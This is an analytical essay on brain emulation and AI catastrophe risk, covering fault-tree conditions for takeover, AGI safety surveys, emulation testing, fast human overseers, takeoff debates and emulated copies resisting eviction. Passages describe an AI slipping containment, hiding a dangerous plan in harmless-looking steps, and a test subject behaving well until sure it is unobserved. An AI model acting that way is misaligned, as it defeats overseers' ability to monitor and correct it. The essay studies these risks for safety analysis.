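Even the simplest model of a human brain would need the 4,500 to 9,000 large AI chips estimated earlier, so hijacked home computers are still useless for running one. A data centre with 100,000 such chips could hold 11 to 22 copies, but its owners would probably notice the chips being used. If emulation required chemical detail, even one copy might not fit in the data centre.

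The objection therefore still partly holds for early emulations. It is weaker for engineered AI, which doesn't have to reproduce the brain's biological detail and may need far less hardware. An AGI could also do a lot of harm without moving if its owners connected it to the internet and people acted on its output.

The objection makes little difference to the ranking of projects. Even if it meant that a dangerous brain simulation could never cause a catastrophe directly, the risk from the simulation in the example would only fall from 0.255% to 0.25%, because its publications would still help other people build AGI that might run on much less.

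### A chain of conditions

The single number *c* hides many separate disagreements. Barrett and Baum separate them with a fault tree, a method that engineers use to study accidents in nuclear power plants. The analyst starts with the accident and works backwards through everything that would have to go wrong. Here the accident is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI much more intelligent than people in all respects, which grows out of a "seed AI" that can improve itself. All six of these conditions must hold:

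- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
- Somebody builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains enough power to dominate the world.
- People fail to make its goals safe.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

If any of the six conditions fails, this kind of catastrophe doesn't happen. The second condition roughly corresponds to *p*, and the other five together make up *c*. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because they think many of the inputs are too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

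The fourth condition in the tree is that people fail to make the AI's goals safe. A project without safety measures is certain to meet this condition because nobody tries to make the goals safe. Containment is also weaker, since the builders haven't restricted what the AI can reach. But a catastrophe still requires the other conditions, so a careless project can end harmlessly because its AI never takes off or because outsiders stop it.

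Invented numbers can again illustrate the effect. If the fourth condition is certain, *c* depends on the other four. When each of those has an 84% chance of holding, *c* is about 50%, as in the earlier example, and when each has a 50% chance, *c* is about 6%. So two people who disagree moderately about each condition can reach estimates of *c* that differ by a factor of eight. If the project that started at 50% does some safety work that has a 40% chance of making the AI's goals safe, its *c* falls to 30%.

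Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for a catastrophe can easily make it look too unlikely. Each number has to be the chance that a condition holds given that the earlier ones do. For example, an AI that has already beaten every attempt at containment is probably very hard to deter, so using the chance that deterrence would fail against an average AI makes the final estimate too low.

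Barrett and Baum also include the dispute between the Singularity Institute and Goertzel in the tree. Some researchers want builders to prove that an AI's goals are safe before they switch it on. Others, including Goertzel, would shape its goals through reward and punishment as it grows, somewhat as parents raise a child. This second approach works only if the takeoff is slow enough for people to take part. Barrett and Baum report an argument that an AGI built earlier would take off more slowly because its hardware would be slower. But building it earlier would also leave less time to design it safely, so the effect of speeding up AGI on the risk is uncertain.

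The tree has separate branches for emulation and brain-inspired AGI. The emulation branch is blocked as long as nobody can turn a scan into a working model, but brain-inspired AGI doesn't depend on that step. A project like Blue Brain could therefore fail at emulation and still contribute to a catastrophe if its findings helped someone else build a different kind of seed AI.

The model covers only AIs that become superintelligent by improving themselves. A project could therefore be dangerous even if the fault tree assigns it zero risk, because the model leaves out serious accidents with weaker systems and Goertzel's greatest worry, that malicious people will use an AGI long before it becomes superintelligent.

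### How many projects work on safety?

The number of careless projects matters partly because projects compete. In a 2016 game-theoretic model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, the risk rises when more teams race for AGI, when each cares more about winning, and when they are closely matched, since cutting corners on safety then gives a bigger advantage.

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to count AGI projects and describe their attitudes to safety. Baum found 45 active projects, and those in universities were less likely than those in companies to work on safety. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published the survey, most of the 45 were not active on AGI safety. The Institute lists the Human Brain Project as one of the three largest, alongside DeepMind and OpenAI.

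Three years later, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) updated the count and found 72 active projects in 37 countries. The total was more than 50% higher than Baum's, mostly because the team searched more widely. When it recounted the projects active in 2017, it found 70.

Fitzgerald and colleagues could identify a position on safety for only 34 of the 72 projects. They coded 18 as active, meaning the project made dedicated safety efforts, 12 as moderate, meaning it acknowledged the issue but made no such efforts, and 4 as dismissive. So a quarter of the projects visibly worked on safety, about the same share as in the recount for 2017 (16 of 70).

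These figures can understate or overstate how much safety work the projects do. The survey used only public information, so some of the 38 projects with no known position may have done safety work privately. A project could also count as active for doing very little. Fitzgerald and colleagues classed the long-running project Cyc as active because its software gives reasons for its conclusions, which human experts can check. That is useful, but it falls far short of a plan for controlling a superintelligence. The coding also doesn't show whether anyone's safety measures would have worked.

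The survey included brain projects because it treated brain emulation as a type of AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues classed Blue Brain as a large academic project with open-source code, humanitarian and intellectual goals, and no identifiable position on safety. They ranked Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project, DeepMind and OpenAI as the four largest projects. They left out the American BRAIN Initiative and Japan's Brain/MINDS because they considered them basic science, though anyone worried about spillover would want to count those too.

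"Large" meant roughly 50 or more full-time staff, along with other signs of size such as funding and publications. The team warned that size was only a rough guide to a project's ability to build AGI. It was a poor guide for Blue Brain, whose many staff were modelling rodent cortex and not trying to build AGI. That also makes the project's silence on AGI safety easy to understand. In the formula, its size is weak evidence about *p*, while its open code and many publications are relevant to *s*.

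The list is out of date. Two of the four largest projects, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, have since closed. Anthropic, now a leading developer of language models, is missing because it was founded in 2021. Fitzgerald and colleagues also excluded work on deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, unless a project said it was trying to build AGI, partly because there was too much of it to survey. Today's language models all use deep learning, so a new survey that kept this rule could miss very capable systems whose makers avoid the word AGI.

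The money for brain-based work has moved as well. In 2020 the biggest brain projects were academic and published a great deal. Flourish, a private company with $500 million, wants to use what it learns about the brain to build AI. It is more likely than Blue Brain was to produce something dangerous itself, and it has a commercial reason to share less.

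## Would an emulated person be safer than an engineered AI?

Emulation will probably arrive too late to be the first AGI, but many people who worry about AI have wished that it could come first. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, the researcher Anna Salamon mentions an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. This is weak evidence, since the workshop was part of the Singularity Summit, a conference for people already interested in such questions, and nobody could check the answer. The participants' reasons matter more than the vote, and some of them would hold even if the builders of an emulation had never thought about safety, while others apply only if the builders care about it.

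### Human values come with the copy

An emulation would start with the goals of the person it copies. Eth asks how anyone could specify fairness or happiness precisely enough for an engineered AI to pursue it. The builders of an emulation could instead copy someone who already understands fairness and cares about it, without finding out how her brain produces that concern. Language models have since made it easier to give an AI the concept of fairness, because they learn from text what people mean by it. But a system can know what people value without acting on it, and a good copy of a decent person would do both. Eth concludes that a correctly built emulation would be generally safe even without much safety work, which would be a large advantage over a carelessly engineered AI.

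The obvious objection is that people aren't very safe. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, point out that humans wage war, favour their own families and political allies, and are easy to manipulate. A straightforward copy of the brain would reproduce these traits. Power also corrupts people. Someone who has never abused power may never have had any, and an emulation that could think faster than everyone else and copy itself might have more power than any head of state. Some forum critics went further, arguing that evolution has favoured people who are good at getting and exploiting power, so a designed mind would probably be safer.

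A corrupt emulation is probably less likely to kill everyone than an AI with an arbitrary goal. A dictator usually wants subjects and friends, while such an AI may have no use for people. But the emulation may be more likely to be deliberately cruel.

All this assumes that the copy is accurate. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online series on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, mentions copies that could do some human tasks but be alien in other ways. Eth worries less about small mistakes because brains tolerate small disturbances. He is probably right about scattered errors, but errors in an emulation might not be scattered. If the software models one kind of receptor incorrectly, the same error will occur at billions of synapses. Alcohol acts mainly on a few kinds of receptor throughout the brain, and a drunk person can still argue fluently while caring much less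 about the consequences. A slightly inaccurate emulation might be permanently impaired in a similar way.

Even a perfect copy could change later. The careers charity 80,000 Hours says human motives might not survive in a strange digital environment. Mineault and colleagues compare the problem to identical twins, whose lives can go very differently. Its builders might also edit the copy to make it cleverer or more obedient. Salamon warns in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

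Mineault and colleagues would rather copy selected features of the brain, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, and leave out its known flaws. This is sensible if researchers can identify the right features. But it loses the main attraction of emulation, which is that nobody has to know which parts of a person make her decent.

### Whom to copy

If an emulation inherits a character, a lot depends on whose it is. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose a way to choose whom to upload, after looking at how institutions chose astronauts, judges and donors for the Human Genome Project. They would recruit volunteers aged 21 to 65 from all over the world and exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, a conviction for violent crime, or one of several psychiatric diagnoses, including antisocial and narcissistic personality disorders. They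 want people who care about others' welfare and have little interest in power. After written tests, the finalists would live with one another and the research team for as long as the project could afford, so the researchers could see how they really behaved.

Feygin and colleagues would also prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at once, in case one of them goes rogue. If each of ten emulations had a 5% chance of turning out dangerous, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%, but the chance that a majority did would be only about 3 in a million. So a team is much safer than a single person if the others can restrain a bad minority, but more dangerous if one bad member can do serious harm alone. The 3-in-a-million figure assumes that the ten go wrong independently, which they wouldn't if they shared a scanning error or if power corrupted them all in the same way.

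Suitable donors may also be hard to recruit. Feygin and colleagues promise donors lifelong support, but the scanning method that Sandberg and Bostrom considered most likely would kill the donors. Few healthy, contented people of 40 would volunteer for that. The first subjects may instead be people who are dying, who arranged to have their brains preserved after death, or who are unusually willing to take risks. That willingness is undesirable in someone who may have to decide whether to switch on a superintelligence.

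Eth expects the first emulations to be more ethical than average, because more people would want to upload someone better than themselves than someone worse, and because the public would debate the choice. But he considers a scenario from the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which emulations become cheaper than human workers. Businesses would then copy whoever earned them the most money, so choosing the first person carefully might not matter for long.

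### Testing a person

The builders could test the emulation as well as the donor. Eth notes that psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people, while nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of machine. Salamon describes a test that no employer can run on a living person, in which the builders would restart an emulation from the same saved state many times, put it in different situations, and use it only in roles where it had behaved predictably. For example, they could offer it a bribe in a hundred different ways, and it would think each offer was the first.

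The builders could partly address the worry about corruption by giving a copy of the emulated person what looked like real power and seeing what it did. But an intelligent subject who knew about such tests might suspect that it was in one and behave well until it was sure it wasn't.

Salamon accepts that moral objections might prevent this kind of testing. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that AI developers should avoid both building unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. These aims conflict badly for emulations, because the likeness to a person that makes an emulation easier to trust also makes many useful tests hard to justify. If an emulation is conscious, each restart erases whatever it has experienced since the last one, whereas restarting a chess program harms nobody. Feygin and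 colleagues also ask whether a contract signed by the donor would bind the copy, and whether it would be ethical to terminate a copy that no longer wanted to work.

### Why haste might cost less

Developers in a race are tempted to skip safety work. Shulman argued in a forum discussion that this temptation would do less damage in emulation. Making an engineered AI capable and giving it good goals are separate jobs, but an emulation gets both its abilities and its motives from the same scan. Any working copy would have roughly human motives, so a hasty team couldn't save much time by leaving out the good ones. Shulman accepted that a team might still settle for a copy with the equivalent of brain damage, but he thought this was a milder problem. Much of the remaining safety work would consist of laws and institutions for emulated people, which could exist before the technology does.

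An emulated person might not be safer, because an emulation could be useful before it was faithful to the original. *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group, attributes to Bostrom the objection that copying someone's values may require higher fidelity than making an agent that can do valuable work. A firm that wants an emulated accountant will test her accounting, but it could easily miss that she had lost her sense of guilt.

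Nobody knows how closely an emulation's decency would track its skill. If both depend on the same details of the brain, Shulman is right that a copy able to do the job would be about as decent as the original. The effects of alcohol suggest that one can change somewhat without an equal change in the other. Shulman himself considered the possibility of untrustworthy emulations in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012), where he wrote that it would be reassuring if the first widely deployed emulations were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or human population.

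A rushed team could also choose a poor donor, since a long selection process is easy to skip. It might even abandon emulation and use what it had learned to build brain-inspired AGI, which would lose the advantage entirely. A weaker form of the argument still survives, because a rushed emulation would most likely be a disturbed or ruthless human mind, and people have long experience of dealing with those, though not with one that runs on a computer.

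### Four thousand years of research

Inherited values would help even a careless project. Salamon and Shulman also have an argument about a project that wants to be careful and needs time. In her talk, Salamon recalls that the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. Suppose an emulation project had the same lead and could run its researchers 1,000 times faster than biological people. Before its rival caught up, they would experience

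4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 years

which they could spend on making AI safe.

Even with simple model neurons, an emulated person running at 1,000 times normal speed would need 1,000 times the computing power estimated earlier, or 3 × 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²⁰ calculations a second. Signals would also have to travel between the chips 1,000 times faster, which may be harder to achieve.

With detailed neurons, the computing requirements become impractical. Mineault and colleagues report that simulating one second of activity in 30,000 to 50,000 detailed neurons takes about 500 core-hours, or 500 hours of work by a single processor core. That is 1.8 million core-seconds, so a real-time simulation would need 36 to 60 cores per neuron. Running a researcher's 86 billion neurons at ordinary speed would therefore take between 3 and 5 trillion cores. Mineault and colleagues mention methods that could make such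 simulations about 100 times faster, but even with those, a researcher at 1,000 times normal speed would need more than 30 trillion cores.

Four thousand years of one person's work is also less than it sounds. Hardware that can run one person 1,000 times faster could instead run about 1,000 people at normal speed, who would also do 4,000 years of work in four years. A rich company could hire that many biological researchers. Speed is better than numbers when each step depends on the previous one, as in a long proof. But the project would need hundreds of fast emulations, and hundreds of times the hardware, to get anything like a research community with 4,000 years of history.

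A four-year lead over other emulation projects shrinks to six months if a company building engineered AI is six months away from AGI. At 1,000 times normal speed, the emulated researchers would then have 500 subjective years. They also get little extra time until the emulations run fast. If the team spends three years getting from its first slow copy to 1,000 times normal speed, one year of its four-year lead remains, worth 1,000 subjective years. The project could also lose its lead through theft. Soviet spies helped to close the American lead in nuclear weapons, and because an emulation is data, a thief who copied the files would get the researchers too.

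The most serious difficulty is that not everything in research speeds up with thought. *Superintelligence 6*, also from the reading group, mentions the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that progress would soon have to wait for slower processes. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose people now spend a share *w* of their research time waiting for things that fast thinkers can't hurry, and thinking becomes *k* times faster. Research as a whole then speeds up by

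1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

| Share of research time spent waiting | Speed-up of research when k = 1,000 | Progress in four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 times | 4,000 years' worth |
| 0.1% | 500 times | 2,000 years' worth |
| 1% | 91 times | 364 years' worth |
| 10% | 9.9 times | 40 years' worth |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 years' worth |

If researchers spend 10% of their time waiting, the four-year lead is worth about 40 years of ordinary research. Running the emulations a million times faster wouldn't change that, because the waiting would still take just as long.

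Safety research on engineered AI can involve long waits, since researchers often have to train a system to see what it does. A training run that takes a month would feel like 83 years to someone thinking 1,000 times faster. Salamon sees this slowness as an advantage because emulated researchers would have far more time to think per unit of computing power, which would give them a reason to develop theory instead of relying on brute force. She also quotes Yudkowsky's joke that as computers improve, the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by a point every 18 months. Emulations would speed up along with the computers, so for them the danger would stop growing in this way.

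The lead-time argument therefore appeals most to people who, like Yudkowsky, expect safety to come from theory and proof. It appeals less to those who, like Goertzel, expect to learn from experiments with early AGIs. Forty extra years would still be extremely valuable, but only to a project that used them to work on safety. A careless project would probably use them to build a more powerful AI sooner.

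### Fast overseers

Emulated researchers might also be better at watching the AI they build. Suppose an AI produces ten million words of plans and code a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so a company would need more than 80 full-time readers. A single emulation running 1,000 times faster could read it all in 40 minutes. An AI can also learn values from human feedback, and Eth argues that fast emulations could give far more of it than biological people can.

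*First human upload as AI Nanny* goes further, suggesting that imperfect uploads, along with narrow AI and other tools, could give the world imperfect but workable protection from dangerous AI. This guardian wouldn't need to be superintelligent. If it were, people would first have to solve the whole problem of controlling a superintelligence.

But overseers who think faster may still not understand what an AI is doing. A weak chess player with a thousand times longer to think may still not see why a grandmaster's move works. An AI could also hide a dangerous plan in a series of steps that each look harmless. Engineered AI may also think faster than an emulation on the same chips. Fast overseers would help most while the AI was about as capable as they were, which is a useful time to notice a problem but might not last long.

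### The second transition

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom gives three reasons in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* for thinking that emulation might be safer, and doubts each of them. First, people understand human minds' performance better than a new AI's, but they know much less about modified emulations, and engineers can design an AI to be understandable. Second, emulations might inherit human values, subject to the problems of fidelity and human nature already described. Third, the takeoff might be slower, perhaps because emulations would use hardware less efficiently, or because they would be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer.

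Eth finds the third reason fairly convincing because the world already has billions of human-level minds and none has taken over, so the first emulation probably wouldn't either. *Superintelligence 27* is more doubtful and says there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. Bostrom thinks a slower takeoff would also have a drawback, because it makes competition between several powerful groups more likely.

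His main objection is that engineered AI would still follow emulation. Engineered AI doesn't have to keep the brain's structure, so it can probably become more powerful than any emulation. Salamon agrees that a world of emulations would be unstable, since emulated researchers could design AGI faster than biological ones. Humanity would then go through two dangerous transitions, first to emulation and then to engineered AI. If engineered AI came first and went well, people might have a powerful and friendly AI to help them with any risks from emulation.

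According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks the second transition, from emulations to AI, should be less explosive than a transition to AI today, because the emulations would already be numerous and fast when the AI arrived. The gap in ability between the AI and those controlling it would be smaller. The leading group might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without much interference.

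Some invented numbers show how much milder it would have to be. Suppose that going straight to engineered AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. Going through emulation carries a 10% risk in the first transition, and if that goes well, a 15% risk when engineered AI arrives. The total risk of the emulation path is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 23.5%

so emulation first is safer by 6.5 percentage points. If the later risk were 25%, the total would be 32.5% and emulation first would be worse. In general, if *a* is the risk of going straight to AI and *e* is the risk of the emulation transition, the later AI transition has to carry a risk below

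(a − e) / (1 − e)

which here is 0.20 / 0.90, or about 22%. The emulations would have to reduce the risk from engineered AI by about a quarter just to make up for the danger they added.

| Risk of the emulation transition | Limit on later AI risk, if going straight to AI carries 30% | Limit on later AI risk, if going straight to AI carries 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 58% |
| 10% | 22% | 56% |
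| 20% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 30% | 0% | 43% |

Someone who puts the risk of going straight to AI at 60% should find emulation attractive even if it is fairly dangerous. If emulation carries a 10% risk, the emulations would only need to reduce the risk of the later transition to AI from 60% to below 56%. Someone who puts the risk of going straight to AI at 5% should reject emulation at every risk in the table, because the transition to emulation alone would be at least as dangerous. This fits Bostrom's view that pessimists about controlling AI have more reason to promote emulation.

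The calculation assumes that the emulations always go on to build engineered AI, but Salamon allows that research might stop for good instead. A one-in-five chance of that would lower the total in the first example from 23.5% to 20.8%. The calculation also leaves out two possibilities that would raise the total. Work on emulation might produce brain-inspired AGI instead, and a world full of emulated people might be too unstable to manage the second transition well.

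It also treats emulation and engineered AI as finished options that someone could simply choose between. Bostrom thinks promoting emulation makes more sense if the two would arrive at about the same time, because extra funding might then change which came first. Bringing emulation forward from 2068 to 2058 would gain very little of this advantage if engineered AGI arrived in 2035.

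## What dangers come from copying and speeding up emulated people?

The comparison between one dangerous transition and two used a made-up risk of 10% for the emulation transition. Some of that risk would come from bad scans and badly chosen donors. The rest would remain even if every emulation were a faithful copy of a decent person, because whoever held the files could make as many copies as the hardware allowed and run them faster than any biological person can think.

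### Which part arrives last?

How suddenly this would happen depends on the order in which the technologies needed for emulation arrive. These are computing power, brain scans and models of how brain cells behave. In *Bad Emulation Advance*, Hanson considers what would follow if each were the last to be ready.

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, teams will already know how to emulate a person and will be waiting until they can afford the hardware. The number of copies will then grow only as computers get cheaper, which everyone can foresee. Many firms compete to make computers, so Hanson worries less about one group getting far ahead.

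Scanning improves fairly gradually, but the industry is small, so a surprise investment could speed it up. A single good scan is enough to make billions or trillions of copies. Copies of the first few people scanned might fill most jobs before anyone had scanned a hundred people. The first team to produce a good scan could gain a lot of power unless it had already made deals with the other teams.

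Hanson thinks progress on cell models is the hardest to predict, because it may depend on a burst of insight. A team could have scans and hardware ready for years and then suddenly learn how to use them.

Suppose one emulation needs 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and a single owner already has 10²¹ when the last piece falls into place. On the first day the owner can run

10²¹ / 10¹⁸ = 1,000 copies

or, if the chips can exchange data fast enough, ten copies at 100 times normal speed. If computing had come last and doubled every two years, the same owner would have needed 20 years to get from one copy to 1,000. If an emulation needed 10²² calculations a second instead, the owner could run only one copy, at a tenth of normal speed.

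Cell models are currently further behind than computing, so the most sudden of Hanson's three cases looks quite likely, and it gets worse the longer they take. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every three years, it would grow about 16,000-fold between 2026 and 2068. For the price of a data centre that could hold 11 to 22 simple emulations today, one could then build a data centre that held at least 180,000. If emulation turned out to need chemical detail, computing might be the last requirement to be met, and the change would be slower.

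### One winner or many?

In November 2008, Hanson and Shulman argued about how brain emulation would develop, on the blog Hanson then shared with Yudkowsky. Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* assumes that emulations are the only machine intelligence and that private investors lead the way. In this scenario, dozens of groups would try once a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and most would fail within a decade. News of the first success would attract enormous investment, and Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted the leader would be much more than a year ahead.

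The leader would then work mainly on making emulations cheaper, by taking shortcuts in the software while checking that the emulated person stayed sane. Meanwhile, ideas would leak to rivals. One firm might make trillions of dollars, and one country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution began there, but Hanson didn't see how anyone could take over the world.

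Shulman replied the same day in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. He argued that once running an emulated engineer costs less than paying a human one, the leading project could copy engineers instead of hiring them. Until then, it would have made its progress with a few thousand people of mixed ability. It could then put millions of copies of its best engineers to work on the problem, and any improvement they made would let the same hardware run more of them.

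He expressed this in three quantities. The stock of knowledge *s* is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving the design. The hardware *h* is the amount of computing the project has, and the efficiency *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

where *e* depends on how much the researchers already know.

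Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people worked for ten years to produce the first cheap emulation, so *s* is 10,000 researcher-years. If the project then gets enough hardware for a million emulated engineers, they can repeat those ten years of work in under four days. What happens after that depends on how much extra research it takes to double the efficiency.

| Research needed for each doubling of efficiency | First doubling | Second | Third |
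|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the total so far | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Ten times the total so far | 33 days | 5 months | 2¼ years |

In the first row, the project becomes about 1,000 times more efficient in six weeks, while in the second it slows down almost at once. In Shulman's equation, more hardware makes everything happen proportionally sooner without changing the shape of the curve. This doesn't quite support his claim that a tenfold increase in hardware could turn steady growth into an immediate explosion. If each improvement is much harder than the last, a project with ten times the hardware still slows down, only earlier. Both rows also leave out the time that any fast researcher would have to spend waiting.

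Shulman's starting condition may also take a while to be met. If an emulation fills 4,500 to 9,000 AI chips and each chip rents for $2 an hour, an emulated engineer costs $9,000 to $18,000 an hour. That cost would have to fall about a hundredfold to drop below that of a human engineer paid $100 an hour, and rivals could use that time to catch up. If there were already plenty of cheap, spare hardware, there might be no delay.

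Hanson thought Shulman had made a basic economic mistake. He argued that a firm that uses its own emulated engineer gives up the money it could have earned by hiring her out, so she costs the firm more than the price of running her. Suppose she costs $10 an hour to run and clients would pay $100. If the firm can't get more hardware, putting her on research costs it $100 an hour. But if it can rent more hardware at the same price, it can hire out one copy and put another on research for $10. Shulman therefore seems to be right until demand pushes up the price of hardware, and Hanson seems to be right after that.

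The economist James Miller argued that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed, so the leader would have no financial advantage. Shulman answered that lenders would need to trust the courts to enforce the debt, and the winner of such a race might be too powerful to sue. A rival also can't use borrowed money to buy the design it lacks.

They disagreed even more about politics. Shulman expected governments to seize any private project once they understood it. He imagined a country with a large share of the world's computers scanning a few loyal experts, testing their copies exhaustively, and regularly restoring them from saved files to keep them loyal. The copies would run its military robots, watch its population, and work at a thousand or a million times normal speed until the country could control the rest of the world. Miller thought the American and Chinese militaries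 might both rush even if they preferred to go slowly, because each would be better off rushing whatever the other did.

Hanson compared Shulman's comments to "crazy paranoid rants". He argued that firms would choose people to scan for sanity and earning power, not fanatical loyalty. He also doubted that copies would stay united, since twins fight and political movements split. Emulation, he argued, would displace competitors by being cheaper, like most technologies, whereas nuclear weapons are good only for war. He thought that people who assume everyone else is preparing for total war can cause one. Shulman replied that he didn't think peace was impossible, but that if a technology lets the winner take everything, peace requires either treaties with inspections or trust in the leader's motives.

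Hanson's case is good if the first emulations are expensive and many teams are close behind. But it depends heavily on his guess that a one-year lead is too short to matter. In the invented example, a one-year lead gives the leading team at least a million researcher-years, a hundred times the work that produced the first emulation. Hanson also forecast that cutting corners would make the software orders of magnitude more efficient. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who understood emulations well enough to do that without driving them insane could also make them smarter.

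### Would copies accept eviction?

The next day Shulman accepted Hanson's competitive world for the sake of argument and asked whether it could last. In that world many firms copy many people, and wages fall until they barely cover the cost of hardware. Hanson preferred that emulations be free people who rent their computers, which means they can lose the computers if they don't pay.

A tiny difference in skill would then decide who survives. If an hour's work by one emulated programmer, Alice, is worth $10 and an hour's work by another, Bob, is worth $10.10, Bob's copies can offer $10.05 for the hardware and Alice's can't. In Shulman's example, a data centre holds millions of Alices who specialise in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, the Alices know that Bobs who have learned the new one will soon take their places on the rented hardware, and that they will die when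 they are evicted.

Shulman doubted that millions of very able people who think alike would accept their fate without resisting. They could use politics or violence to take property from its owners, and many other emulations who expected the same fate might help them. So biological people could keep their wealth only if somebody had a reliable way to make whole populations of copies obey. But anyone with that much control over emulations could also use them to conquer everyone else.

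An evicted emulation doesn't have to die, so the dilemma is less strict than it sounds. An owner could store a copy of Alice as a file, or a law could guarantee every emulation some slow computing time. In Hanson's scenario, emulations can also own capital, and a copy of Alice with shares in the data centre would lose less when her skills went out of date. Governments would have to make these choices before the copying began, since unlimited copying could use up any reserve they set aside.

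### Copies that act as one organism

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) examines what would happen if the copies did accept deletion. It defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, somewhat like ants in a colony.

Such a group would be very productive. It could save an emulated accountant when she is rested and interested in the work, then start a new copy for every short task and delete it an hour later. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times on tasks that take under an hour. The group could also teach a subject to a million copies in different ways, keep the best student and delete the rest. An emulation who wanted to go on living would object to both practices.

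People with ordinary values might agree to having their copies deleted. Some think they survive if a close enough copy does, so deletion is no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman mentions a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teleporter that destroys the original body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might agree for the sake of a cause, as soldiers do. The survey is weak evidence about what a copy would do with minutes to live, and most people might refuse. But a firm can copy the few who agree, so the average person's attitude hardly matters.

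Suppose one emulation in 1,000 belongs to a willing lineage, and competition lets that lineage grow 10% faster than the others each week. It would make up half the population after about 73 weeks and 99.9% after another 73. People who wanted lives of their own would become rare, even if everyone in the first generation were decent and nobody changed their mind.

The same pressure applies to changes within a lineage. If a modification to the brain software makes an emulation more productive but might also drive it insane or alter its values, a group that refuses the modification may be unable to afford hardware. Shulman worries that many such steps could produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would consider worthless, without happiness, humour or perhaps even conscious experience. If this population spread into space, competition could push it to use nearly all the resources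 it found to expand faster.

Superorganisms would also change the incentives for war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike, after which retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. That would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism would lose members it would have deleted anyway, and it could regrow from 10% to full size in a little over three doublings. Shulman cites economic models in which an emulation economy doubles every few weeks. At one doubling every three weeks, regrowth might take about ten weeks.

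He thinks the same abilities could prevent such a war. Two rival governments, each staffed by copies of a different person, could set up joint inspection teams to enforce a treaty. Every inspector could raise the alarm. Inspectors' messages would be short and public so that they couldn't contain hidden codes, and regularly restoring the inspectors from saved files would stop them from taking secrets home. Extending this system to everyone would create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority able to overrule any challenger.

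A singleton could stop the competition that erodes values, but it could also make a tyranny permanent. Copies of one official could watch every resident without growing tired or sympathetic. Superorganisms therefore make the erosion of values less likely and permanent tyranny more likely, and Shulman doesn't estimate the net effect. He suggests selecting and testing the first emulations carefully, so that if one lineage ends up in charge, it has humane values. That only works if its members stay in charge until they can end the competition, because choosing the founders carefully doesn't slow the selection among their copies.

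### Can anyone protect a computer full of people?

Eckersley and Sandberg conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that the danger probably depends on the order in which research proceeds. They think it would broadly be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This is close to Hanson's argument about computing, but it offers little reassurance if emulation is decades away.

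They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. If technicians had stored scans of 1,000 people by the time the cell models were finished, the owner in the earlier example could run 1,000 different people instead of 1,000 copies of one. The different people would find it harder to form the united group that Shulman feared. But finishing the cell models last is also Hanson's most sudden case, so the safest order depends on whether a sudden change is worse than one dominated by a single lineage. Eckersley and Sandberg say this prediction depends on the scenario.

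Eckersley and Sandberg's other main question is whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They put it in terms of CPU cycles, the basic steps a processor performs. An emulation needs computing power to think, so stealing that power is more like seizing someone's food and home than like stealing a film. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over computing power, but expect it to destabilise relations between countries if computing power is easy to steal.

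A forum notice of the paper, *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, highlights a "disturbing" scenario called "The Attacker Always Wins". In such a world, stolen computers could run more copies of the thief, and those copies could steal more computers. A group that stole an emulated person's files could put copies of that person to work or torture them for secrets. A country that expected to lose its computers to a rival might bomb the rival's data centres first.

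Small changes in the balance between thieves and defenders could have large effects. Suppose thieves start with 100 machines, and each machine captures an average of 1.1 others before defenders shut it down. After 50 rounds, the thieves are capturing more than 11,000 machines at a time. If the average is 0.9, they have almost certainly died out by then. Early emulations would spread less easily because each would need so much hardware, but every gain in efficiency would weaken that protection.

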